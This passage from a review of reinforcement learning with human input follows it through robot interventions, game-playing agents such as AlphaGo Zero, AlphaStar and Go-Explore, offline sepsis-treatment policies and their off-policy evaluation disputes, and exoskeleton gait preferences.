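### Getting more from each intervention

Several papers from 2026 keep HIL-SERL's basic design and change what the algorithm learns from a takeover. One problem they address is that a rescue can lead the algorithm to overvalue the mistake that came before it. Suppose the robot misaligns a part at step 40, the operator takes over at step 60, and the task succeeds at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.98, the algorithm can then assign the mistake a value of about $0.98^{60}=0.30$. Without the operator, the mistake might have led to failure and a value of zero.

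Liu and colleagues try to find such mistakes and lower their value. They train a network on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, then look for a drop in that estimate shortly before each intervention. If the robot's action still has a higher estimated value than the operator's, the system subtracts the difference from the values in the faulty stretch, with the largest deductions near its end. It also moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the one the robot would have taken.

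On five tasks, the full method had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and training time fell from 81 minutes to 63. In a shorter test on inserting a block, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the corrected values, so the correction seems to help. But it relies on steady progress, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may misjudge tasks in which the robot has to repeat a movement or temporarily undo its work.

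*OHP-RL* also records both the operator's action and the one it replaced, and treats them as a preference. The policy moves towards the first and away from the second, with a strength that depends on how much better the operator's action still seems. The target for this strength is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A}},$$

where $A$ is the estimated value of the operator's action minus that of the robot's current choice. If they are equally good, $\beta$ is 0.5. With a single reward of 1 for success, and leaving aside any bonus for exploration, $A$ stays between −1 and 1, so $\beta$ stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. The operator's influence weakens as the robot improves, but it never disappears in the situations where the operator stepped in. In situations without interventions, training pushes it towards zero.

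This lasting influence can be useful when the reward leaves something out. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot must press a bell from above. The reward only required the press, so a robot trained without the preferences often moved sideways near the bell, which can tip the bell over. The operator's corrections showed the robot how to press it, so they helped define the goal as well as guide the search. The paper reports faster learning and less human intervention than earlier methods on three tasks with a physical arm. *Res-HIL* (2026) combines the two uses differently. It keeps an imitation policy fixed, trains a second policy to adjust its actions, and uses the timing of interventions to change the reward.

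Deng and colleagues found that some human corrections are better left out. A correction can make the policy so certain of one action that it stops exploring. In their test task, touching a cube, a correction on average changed this certainty about 50 times as much as a step from the robot's own exploration. Their method, E2HiL, leaves out the examples with the most extreme effects and those with almost none. It discards roughly 15% of each batch when updating the policy, and most of these examples come from interventions.

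The cube could be in either of two places. A robot trained with E2HiL learned to reach the first after about 10,000 steps, kept exploring, found the second at 20,000 and had mastered it by 33,000. HIL-SERL learned more slowly and needed more help. On six other tasks, adding E2HiL to HIL-SERL raised average success from 66.7% to 84.2%. The gain depended on which examples were discarded, since discarding the same number at random didn't produce a comparable improvement.

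Even with E2HiL, people controlled 50% of the robot's steps on those six tasks, down from 59%. Deng's and Liu's teams both started from versions of HIL-SERL that failed at least a third of the time, which left them much more room for improvement than Luo and colleagues would have had. Their methods may add less where HIL-SERL already works well.

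## Game playing: when human knowledge helps and when it is overtaken

Luo and colleagues' robot learned nothing without human data in the time they allowed, and nobody ran it longer to see whether it would eventually succeed alone. In games, attempts are easy to repeat and scores are exact, so researchers can find out by training one agent with human data and another without it, then having the two play each other.

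Most of the famous results used demonstrations, which are records of human play, rather than live feedback. The Go and StarCraft players whose games went into training were playing for their own reasons, with no learning agent to watch or correct. Live feedback in games has mostly been used in smaller experiments, such as the Atari agents trained from comparisons or the Bowling agent trained with 15 minutes of praise. Even when an agent surpasses the human play it learned from, a human judge might still have been useful to it.

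### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, and human games helped it decide which ones to consider. One network learned to predict the moves of strong players and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner from games the program played against itself. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the human data consisted of 100,000 games by top amateurs.

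Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, left these games out. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with random moves and learns only by playing itself. A single network looks at the board and produces $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for every possible move, and $v$, an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, spending more of them on moves that look promising. The share each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which usually favours much stronger moves than the network's first guess. Training then minimises

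$$(z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The first term pulls the estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's guesses towards the moves the search preferred, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

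Rewards are never rare in this arrangement, because one side wins every game even when both play at random. Each result therefore carries about one bit of information, whereas a random attempt at the ten-step task carried almost none. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay close.

| Training time | AlphaGo Zero's strength |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Beats a player with the same network trained to imitate human games |
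| 36 hours | Overtakes the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 72 hours | Beats that version 100–0 |
| 40 days, with a larger network | Beats AlphaGo Master, which used human data, 89–11 |

The 100–0 result, though the best known, is a poor measure of how much the human games contributed, because the new program also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo rating points. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games, and one with a 1,200-point lead loses about one in a thousand. The new design could therefore have produced a score close to 100–0 by itself. The match against AlphaGo Master is more informative, since Master had the same algorithm and type of network but also used human games and hand-designed features.

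The network trained to imitate human games played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the network trained by self-play caught up in playing strength in less than a day. The human games therefore saved very little time, but self-play required a huge number of games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three days, which would take a person playing one game an hour nonstop about 560 years. Relying on self-play in this way makes sense only if each trial requires almost no time or resources.

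The 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* objects to calling this learning without human knowledge, because the designers supplied the rules and a representation suited to the game, and built in the tree search rather than having the program learn it from data. The objection is fair, and it agrees with Retzlaff and colleagues' view that people shape every "unaided" agent, although AlphaGo Zero was given no advice about how to play well.

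### Two arguments against relying on human knowledge

Go is one of the main examples in a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
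3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computing for search and learning.

Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers who plan for a fixed amount of computing will find human knowledge indispensable, but far more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but Sutton says that in practice time spent on one is taken from the other, and that systems full of human knowledge tend to become too complicated to benefit from more computing.

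The second premise supports much of the case for adding a human. A factory that needs a robot working next month needs short-term results, and the essay gives no way to tell how long the short term will last for a particular task. Cheaper computing also makes simulated trials cheaper, but it doesn't make a physical arm move any faster. Go doesn't fit the essay perfectly either. Sutton mainly criticizes knowledge that researchers write into a system by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned its human knowledge from recorded games, and learning is one of the two methods he recommends.

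In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton extend the argument to data and feedback. They claim that in mathematics, coding and science, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent has already been used in training or soon will be. They add that human judgement limits what an agent can learn, because an agent rewarded for pleasing an expert cannot discover a strategy the expert fails to appreciate. They argue that learning from an agent's own experience avoids both limits, because that experience keeps growing as the agent improves, and rewards can come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, resting heart rates or the strength of a new material. They conclude that the most capable agents will learn mainly from experience.

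One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The human proofs were only about 0.1 percent of the total, but the program started from them. A proof checker is also as exact as the rules of Go. Silver and Sutton admit that the earlier game-playing agents did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with rewards that are hard to define. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the world will supply suitable rewards, and the success in games does little to support that claim.

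Their own solution still uses human feedback. A user would state a goal such as getting fitter, a network would turn it into a combination of measurable signals, and the user's satisfaction would correct that combination over time. They object to an expert approving an action before anyone has seen its consequences, and contrast an expert's verdict on a cake recipe with the report of somebody who has eaten the cake. By that standard, the Bowling trainers who waited to see how many pins fell gave better feedback, because they were judging a result.

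### Montezuma's Revenge

Some games give a learning agent almost no reward to learn from at the start. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores chambers full of traps. To reach the first reward, a key, the player must climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen found in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

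The agent learned from a single recorded game, used much as jump-start reinforcement learning uses a guide policy. It first played from a saved position near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, the starting point moved back a little. In a simple test task with two actions per step, this reduced the training time for $N$ steps from the order of $2^N$ to the order of $N^2$.

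The demonstration scored 71,500 and the trained agent 74,500. The agent had picked up more diamonds and exploited the fact that a key reappears, which Salimans and Chen had not known. They describe themselves as novices at the game and had recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. Expert players score more than ten times as much without such a tool. Fifteen minutes of corrected play was therefore enough to train the agent, but the training also required 128 graphics processors for two weeks and about 50 billion frames of play. Because this was expensive, Salimans and Chen trained only one such agent. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall.

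Two years later, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) showed that the human recording was unnecessary. The researchers thought earlier agents explored badly because they lost track of promising places or failed to get back to them. Their system, Go-Explore, shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats similar images as one place. It keeps a list of every place it has reached and the best route to each. It then repeatedly picks a place from the list, restores the saved game at that point, takes about 100 random actions and adds any new places to the list.

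This search produces recordings of lucky play rather than a policy that can cope with surprises. For the second stage, Ecoffet's team therefore used a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, replacing the human recording with ten from Go-Explore. The table shows average scores under a standard test in which the game randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, so that an agent can't succeed by replaying a memorised sequence.

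| Player | Human contribution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen's agent | One demonstration | 10,000 |
| Go-Explore | None specific to the game | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | A list of what to keep track of | 1,731,645 |
| Average human player | – | 4,753 |

Go-Explore needed no human demonstration and no more computing than the agent that had one. It used 30 billion frames, from ten searches of 2 billion each and 10 billion of training, while the agent with the human recording used 50 billion. A better search made the demonstration unnecessary, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that a demonstration is a handicap.

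A different kind of human knowledge still helped a great deal. When the researchers set Go-Explore to distinguish places by room, position, level and the keys it held, and to favour certain of these places, its average score rose about fortyfold and passed the human record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall, a similar description raised the average from 6,954 to 102,571. Someone who understood the game had to decide once which features mattered and write small programs to read them off the screen, but nobody had to play well or watch the training.

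Live guidance can also help in Montezuma's Revenge. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which a person corrects the agent's choice of the next subgoal, such as which object to head for, while the agent learns the movements by trial and error. The method needed substantially less data than conventional imitation learning. This division of labour makes sense because people know where to go next but would find it tedious to specify every joystick movement.

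### StarCraft, where winning is not enough

In the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. A game takes around ten minutes and thousands of actions, with about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

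AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 300,000 hours of play, counting both players, though none of it was at DeepMind's request. Imitation alone put the agent above 84% of human players. The remaining improvement came from reinforcement learning against a large pool of its own earlier and rival versions, but human play still influenced this stage. The system penalized the agent for departing from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game, including the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units.

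The team tested each of these uses on a reduced version of the problem with one map and one match-up. On the rating scale below, a program that never acts scores 0, and the strongest built-in computer opponent they tested scores 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
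| The same, with the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

A rating of 149 implies winning only about 70% of the points against an opponent that never acts. More surprisingly, starting from human play and then practising freely added only 84 rating points to imitation, while the two continuing influences added 520. The opposite happened with the cable-routing robot in *ReF-HIL*, where a penalty for departing from human actions halved the success rate.

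The difference probably lies in how free practice affects the agent. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that is already good with ground troops. Building aircraft makes its results worse at first because it doesn't yet know how to use them, so ordinary exploration abandons aircraft long before they would improve its results. Self-play can also cycle through strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cable robot had one goal and could measure its progress towards it, but a StarCraft agent can keep winning against its current opponents while forgetting strategies that it will need against others. The human records keep those strategies in use.

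The test stopped after $10^{10}$ steps, whereas the full system trained for 44 days, with 32 specialised processors for each of its 12 learning agents. The agent without human data might have improved with that much training. The designers had also built the rest of the system around human data, and someone designing a system without it might have chosen a different method.

Written advice can replace recorded games in newer agents based on language models. In *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025), a language model played a text version of StarCraft II with expert tactics and a list of priorities in its instructions. It beat a strong built-in opponent when it had both, and lost when the researchers removed either. Without the tactics, the model collected plenty of gas but did not spend it on carriers, a powerful late-game ship. The researchers ran only three games per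 condition, too few to measure the effect reliably. The model did no trial-and-error learning, so the experts' knowledge replaced exploration entirely.

### Minecraft, from human video to practice alone

Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools, each of which gives access to the next. The agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) uses a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and takes 20 actions a second. At that rate, collecting one log from a tree takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would need, on average, nearly four billion years of play to get 60 presses in a row.

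Online videos of people playing Minecraft are plentiful, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker's team at OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their inputs. The team used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled actions.

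Imitation taught the agent basic skills but did not make it very efficient. It made a crafting table, an early item, 0.19 times an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to make diamond tools, which take a proficient player at least 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues say such tasks are impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning.

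Within seven months, in January 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reported an agent, Dreamer, that collected diamonds from scratch, with no human play. Dreamer learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to, and uses these predictions to improve its behaviour. The result shows that agents don't need human video to collect diamonds, but it doesn't fully contradict Baker and colleagues. Making tools from a diamond takes a further step, and their claim was about the full mouse-and-keyboard controls. Many Minecraft agents have had shortcuts for attacking and crafting, which greatly shorten the search.

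*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the next version, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds from recorded play alone. It practiced entirely inside its world model, without taking any action in the game during training, and substantially outperformed OpenAI's imitation agent with a hundredth of the data. So by 2025, agents could learn to obtain diamonds from either practice in the game or recordings alone, and the choice depended on which was easier to get.

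### How soon an unaided search finds something useful

These games differ most in how often an unaided agent reaches a reward it can learn from. If that happens once in $n$ attempts and each attempt costs $c$, the first useful success costs about $nc$, and human data is worth buying when it costs less than that. In Go, $n$ is 1, since every game has a winner. In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching the first key takes about half a million random steps, which is only a few hours of play, but each later reward requires another unlikely sequence. Getting a log in Minecraft takes around $2^{61}$ random steps.

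Cheaper computing alone does little to make $2^{61}$ steps feasible. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take 80 years for $2^{61}$ steps to cost what $2^{21}$, or about two million, cost today. In both Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft, a better way to search removed the need for human play by reducing $n$. Sutton's lesson holds in these cases, but nobody could have predicted from the price of processors when it would hold.

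StarCraft shows why the reward must help the agent keep improving. An agent can win practice games without learning anything about the strategies that beat strong players. People can also build their knowledge into the reward instead of providing examples. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI Five, which defeated a professional team at the game Dota 2, relied on handcrafted rewards, simplified rules and some hard-coded behaviour.

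The other factor, the time and resources each attempt takes, separates all of these games from laboratory work. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore produced a reliable policy in 99% of runs. It relied on restoring the simulator to earlier states, which no one can do with a real arm. Another version returns to earlier states through its own actions. With game knowledge supplied, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, well above the human average but far below the 1.7 million of the version that could restore saved games. The version without game knowledge used 30 billion frames, which would take about 16 years of continuous play even at the speed of an Atari game.

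## Healthcare: using expertise where patients cannot be experimented on freely

Doctors may not experiment freely with drugs because nothing can undo a wrong dose, whereas Go-Explore could restore a game to an earlier state. This changes the first premise of the argument for adding a human, because unaided exploration would certainly do harm. A clinician judging doses live would prevent only some of that harm, since they could veto an obviously dangerous dose but would see how a doubtful one turned out only after a patient had received it.

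Most researchers therefore rely on offline reinforcement learning from hospital records. Experts can still choose the reward, limit the actions the agent considers, and review the policy before anyone uses it.

Very few of the results come from patients whom an agent helped to treat, so the results need to be graded by type of study. *Retrospective* studies apply a policy to the records of patients doctors have already treated. *Simulated* studies use invented patients or a virtual device. *Prospective* studies collect new data from people who use the system or respond to its advice.

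### Learning sepsis treatment from records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to keep blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree on how much of each to give and when.

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment through reinforcement learning is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm grouped these descriptions into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions.

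The researchers counted what had followed each action in each state to estimate how likely it was to lead to every other state. The reward was 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The algorithm then calculated how good the current policy was in every state, switched to any action with a higher estimated value, and repeated this until no switch helped. It explored using only the estimated probabilities, so it needed no new patients.

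Learning from clinicians' recorded actions differs from live human feedback because the clinicians never saw the agent's choices and so could not correct them. The same was true of the StarCraft players whose games AlphaStar imitated.

The same is true even when an algorithm deliberately copies doctors. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, trained a model on 13,762 heart patients to decide each day which of 500 drugs to give. Training minimises

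$$\varepsilon L_{RL} + (1-\varepsilon)L_{SL},$$

where $L_{RL}$ falls as the predicted outcome for the patient improves, $L_{SL}$ falls as the recommendations get closer to what doctors prescribed, and $\varepsilon$ sets the balance. Guo and colleagues included the second term because reinforcement learning alone may recommend treatments that differ obviously, and riskily, from a doctor's. Their results are retrospective.

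### Estimating how an untried policy would have done

Researchers must then evaluate a learned policy without using it on patients. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of patients whose doctors followed their own judgment to estimate how the policy would have performed.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patient records, 900 patients are mildly ill and 100 are severely ill. A policy would give all of them a certain drug, but doctors gave it to 450 of the mild patients and only 2 of the severe ones. A plain average over these 452 patients would barely reflect severe illness. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. A mild patient had a 50% chance of receiving the drug, so each treated one counts as 2 people. A severe patient had a 2% chance, so each treated one counts as 50. The weighted group again contains 900 mild and 100 severe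 patients.

If 405 of the 450 treated mild patients and both severe patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 91%. The estimate would fall to 86% if one severe patient had died and to 81% if both had. Each of these deaths would lower the estimate by five percentage points, as large as the benefit of many useful treatments.

Sepsis treatment makes this worse because it involves a series of decisions, and the weights multiply. A patient's weight is

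$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors would. If the new policy always recommends exactly one action, the top of the fraction is 0 whenever the doctor did something else, and one such step removes the patient from the estimate. If doctors chose the recommended action half the time, a patient with 13 steps would match the policy throughout only once in 8,192 cases.

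Most sepsis studies use the *weighted* form,

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n},$$

where $R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the range of real outcomes, but introduces some bias.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that few patients' records could be used to evaluate a learned policy. Of 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, an average of 25 had received exactly the treatment the policy recommended. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

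In one test, the policy that scored best was never to treat anyone. The evaluation gave weight only to patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors. Doctors usually leave patients untreated because they are less ill, so the policy's high score reflected the better health of these patients.

The calculation also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors give less fluid to frail patients and the record omits frailty, low doses will appear to have caused deaths that frailty caused. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records are complete, so researchers must ask clinicians what might be missing.

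### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model from different clusterings. They kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to 100, weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician's policy a median value of 84.5 and the doctors' decisions 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, with vasopressors used 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

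Such results raised high hopes. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. But the evidence was entirely retrospective. Testing a policy on records from other hospitals guards against one that merely fits the habits of a single hospital, but not against a flaw in the evaluation method, which would affect the results from every hospital.

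Gottesman and colleagues had already described two such flaws in a paper published a few months earlier, which shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper. One was that a policy of never treating anyone scored highly. The other arose when comparing recommended doses with actual ones. In their data, mortality was lowest where the two agreed, but this was also true when the "recommendations" were random or were always to do nothing. Sicker patients receive much larger doses and die more often, so a large gap between the two doses mostly identifies very sick patients. The AI Clinician's similar result is therefore weak evidence that its doses were better.

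In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that never treating anyone had also outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 versions. They rebuilt the method using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one of these patients, the rebuilt agent advised no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. They suspected that the scoring largely left difficult cases out of the agent's score. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it hardly affects the agent's score if the agent would have done something different.

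In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) objected that Jeter's team had used different patients, a different model and a single example. The doctors in that example had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. Komorowski's team added that the AI Clinician prescribed more vasopressor than doctors did, so it had not learned to withhold treatment, and that it could choose only actions that doctors took fairly often.

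The reply answers the criticism based on the rebuilt model well, since that model is weak evidence about the original. It defends the scores less successfully. Komorowski and colleagues explain that never treating anyone scores highly because the method then considers only healthy patients, but this means a terrible policy can get a high score. The limit on actions was also loose. In 237 of the 750 states, the recommended action was one that doctors had taken at most 5% of the time. Three such decisions in a row would occur in at most one recorded patient in 8,000. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids statistical off-policy evaluation for sepsis because an obviously bad policy can score very well.

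Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

### Choosing the reward, limiting the actions and reviewing the policy

The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the agent for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level, since a reward that depends only on survival does not teach it what vasopressors are for. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival, as several clinical trials had found. An intermediate reward would make learning easier, as shaping does, but medical evidence is needed to show that it leads towards the right goal.

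Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, tried to combine the two views. Their reward includes changes in standard severity scores and in two blood measurements that a separate model had linked to death. The algorithm uses the treatments doctors gave to estimate how much weight each component should have. They report better policies than the doctors', but again only in a retrospective evaluation.

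Deciding how to limit the agent's actions also requires medical knowledge. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it did so far more often than doctors, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and had no other way to provide it. The overuse disappeared once the agent could also give fluids and vasopressors. With too much freedom, however, agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Many of these patients had died despite aggressive treatment, and almost none had gone without it, so the records contained little evidence that doing nothing was worse.

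In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) limited the agent to situations in which doctors disagree. They searched 15,653 intensive-care stays for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure who had received different treatments. This reduced 102,844 moments in the records to 19 kinds of situation. In each, the agent chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors. In all other situations, it follows normal practice.

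Because the policy rarely departs from what doctors did, far more patients remain in the evaluation. The effective sample size, which measures how much of the data the estimate really uses, was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts on the same data had a few hundred at most. However, such a policy can only choose among treatments that are already common. Gottesman and colleagues consider this the right ambition for retrospective data, which can be used to find out which of doctors' existing decisions worked best, but not to discover a remarkable treatment nobody has tried.

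A clinician can also read a policy with 19 entries. For the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been likely to die regardless of treatment, and say that the recommendation needs further investigation. During development, clinicians' comments led the team to add information about patients and to concentrate on those with dangerously low pressure. With survival as the reward, the estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37, on a scale set by the rewards. Human feedback improved an offline policy here, at least by a retrospective measure, but the clinicians commented on the policy as a whole and researchers then changed the design by hand.

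Better records also help. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* uses data from 28,232 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin in the control groups of four clinical trials. Trial staff collected the data carefully and monitored how fast each patient's blood clotted, so the records contain 892,333 pairs of doses and responses. A sepsis agent, by contrast, may have to wait until a patient dies or is discharged to learn anything. However, the warfarin model was still built from retrospective data.

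### Tests with doctors

The AI Clinician's developers planned to introduce it in stages. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, it would first run in "shadow mode" in British hospitals, without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes this stage as a safety test in which off-duty clinicians looked at batches of patient data. In the second stage, the system would run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units.

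The registry entry for that second stage, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists an observational study with 64 planned participants, due to finish in June 2023. The entry was last updated in February 2023, and in June 2026 it still listed the study's status as unknown. An observational study of 64 people could show whether doctors find the advice acceptable, but it would be very unlikely to show whether the advice saves lives. Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of critical care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on its subject as retrospective and suitable for generating hypotheses.

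A larger prospective experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), tested doctors' decisions instead of patients' outcomes. It used a different model, which compares a patient with similar past patients and ranks 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors by predicted mortality. In a retrospective test on 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions, but not in complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, where doctors would most want help.

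The team then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six written descriptions of complicated cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Each physician saw one kind of advice, but decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
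| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. When the recommendation was poor, they often moved one step away from it, for example to a slightly different dose, and these nearby choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Some said that the advice made them think harder about the patient. But the improvement over unaided physicians could be due to chance, and the physicians' decisions were not used to treat anyone.

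Gottesman and colleagues had suggested that a policy should offer several options, partly because more recorded patients would then match it. In this experiment, several options gave no clear benefit, and some physicians found contradictory suggestions frustrating. The format that makes a policy easier to evaluate may not help physicians most.

The experiment also weakens the second premise, that some people already know what good behaviour looks like. Without advice, experienced physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time, and as a group they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per sepsis case. Good treatment may therefore be harder to judge than a task like plugging in a cable, where anyone can see the result.

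### When patients can judge for themselves

Live feedback becomes practical when a poor trial causes only discomfort and the result is immediate. An exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs, has many settings, such as step length and duration. Sensors can measure its energy use but not how comfortable it feels.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) used wearers' feedback to choose an exoskeleton's walking settings. The wearer walks with one setting, then another, and says which was better. They can also suggest a change, such as longer steps. The algorithm updates its estimate of what this person likes and chooses the next setting to try. As with Christiano's video clips, people found comparisons easier to give than scores. The method consistently found settings that the wearers preferred.

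Here feedback defines the goal and keeps the number of trials manageable. Six settings with five levels each give 15,625 possible gaits, and trying each for a minute would take 260 hours. The algorithm assumes that similar gaits feel similar, so it can use one answer to learn about many gaits the person never has to try. Later in 2020, the same group extended the method to six settings at once by searching along one line through the possible gaits at a time. In 2021 it introduced ROIAL, a version that also learns to avoid gaits the wearer is likely to find unacceptable.

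These prospective results come from people wearing a real exoskeleton, but the groups were very small and the participants were not disabled. Exoskeletons are largely meant for people with paralysis, who may have little feeling in their legs and so may find it harder to judge a gait.

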